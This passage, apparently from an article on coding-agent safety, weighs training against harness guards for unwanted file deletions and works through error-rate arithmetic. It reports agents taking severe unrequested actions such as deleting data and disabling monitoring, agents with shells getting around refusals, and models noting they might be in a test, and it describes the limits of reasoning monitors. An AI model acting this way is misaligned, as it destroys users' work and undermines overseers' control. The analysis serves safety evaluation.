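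Training also affects how well the guards work, since an agent with a shell can often get around a refusal. Astra's result on Auto-review denials suggests that developers can train how an agent responds to a refusal, at least when the refusal is explicit. OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever against misaligned behavior and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

This argument assumes that the model has the relevant information. The agent in Bengaluru had identified the right cache folder, but Bash removed the reference to it after the model issued the command. Better knowledge of Bash's quoting rules would have helped, but better judgment about the user's wishes would not. Neither helps if the harness alters a correct command before it runs.

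Training may also have to be repeated for each new model, and the results can get worse. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.5 but took severe unrequested actions more often.

### Small error rates over many commands

A low error rate can still produce regular losses, because agents run so many commands. If a model makes a harmful mistake in a fraction *p* of its deletion commands, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* commands is

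1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

- An agent runs 50 deletion commands a day for 250 working days, which makes 12,500 a year.
- One deletion command in 100,000 destroys something the user wanted to keep.
- A company has 200 developers, each with one such agent.
- Better training would make these mistakes ten times rarer.
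- A guard in the harness would stop 95% of the mistakes that reach it.

| Protection | Chance that a given developer has a loss in a year | Expected losses per year in the company |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 11.8% | 25 |
| Better training | 1.2% | 2.5 |
| The guard | 0.6% | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.06% | 0.125 |

With the original model, 99.999% of deletions are correct, but the company still has a loss about every two weeks. Better training reduces that to about one every five months. With both measures, the company can expect one loss every eight years.

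The last row assumes that the guard catches the same share of mistakes after the extra training as before. That share might fall if the training mostly removes obvious mistakes, such as deleting a home directory, and leaves mistakes like `results-old`, which a guard can't recognize. Mistakes also aren't independent in practice. Every copy of a model may have the same habit, as GPT-5.6 did with `HOME`, so many users can lose files in the same week, even though the expected number of losses doesn't change.

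No company has published a figure that could replace the assumed rate of one in 100,000. OpenAI called the July deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder, but a rate can't be calculated from a handful of cases without knowing how many commands Codex ran. The closest measurement is in the Astra card, for which OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 73 tasks (0.135%) for Sol and 34 (0.063%) for Astra. A developer who gives an agent 20 such tasks a day, also an assumed number, would see about seven flags a year with Sol and three with Astra.

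Those flags cover everything from deleted data to disabled monitoring, so they don't measure how many files were lost. A model assigned them in a simulation of work at OpenAI. An accidental error in a path might not be flagged, because the monitor checks the model's reasoning for misaligned behavior. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

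A model that makes no errors in testing may still make them in use, as OpenAI acknowledges for its own evaluations. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with an error rate of about one in 333. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 deletions goes wrong, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a loss, on commands like those users' agents actually run.
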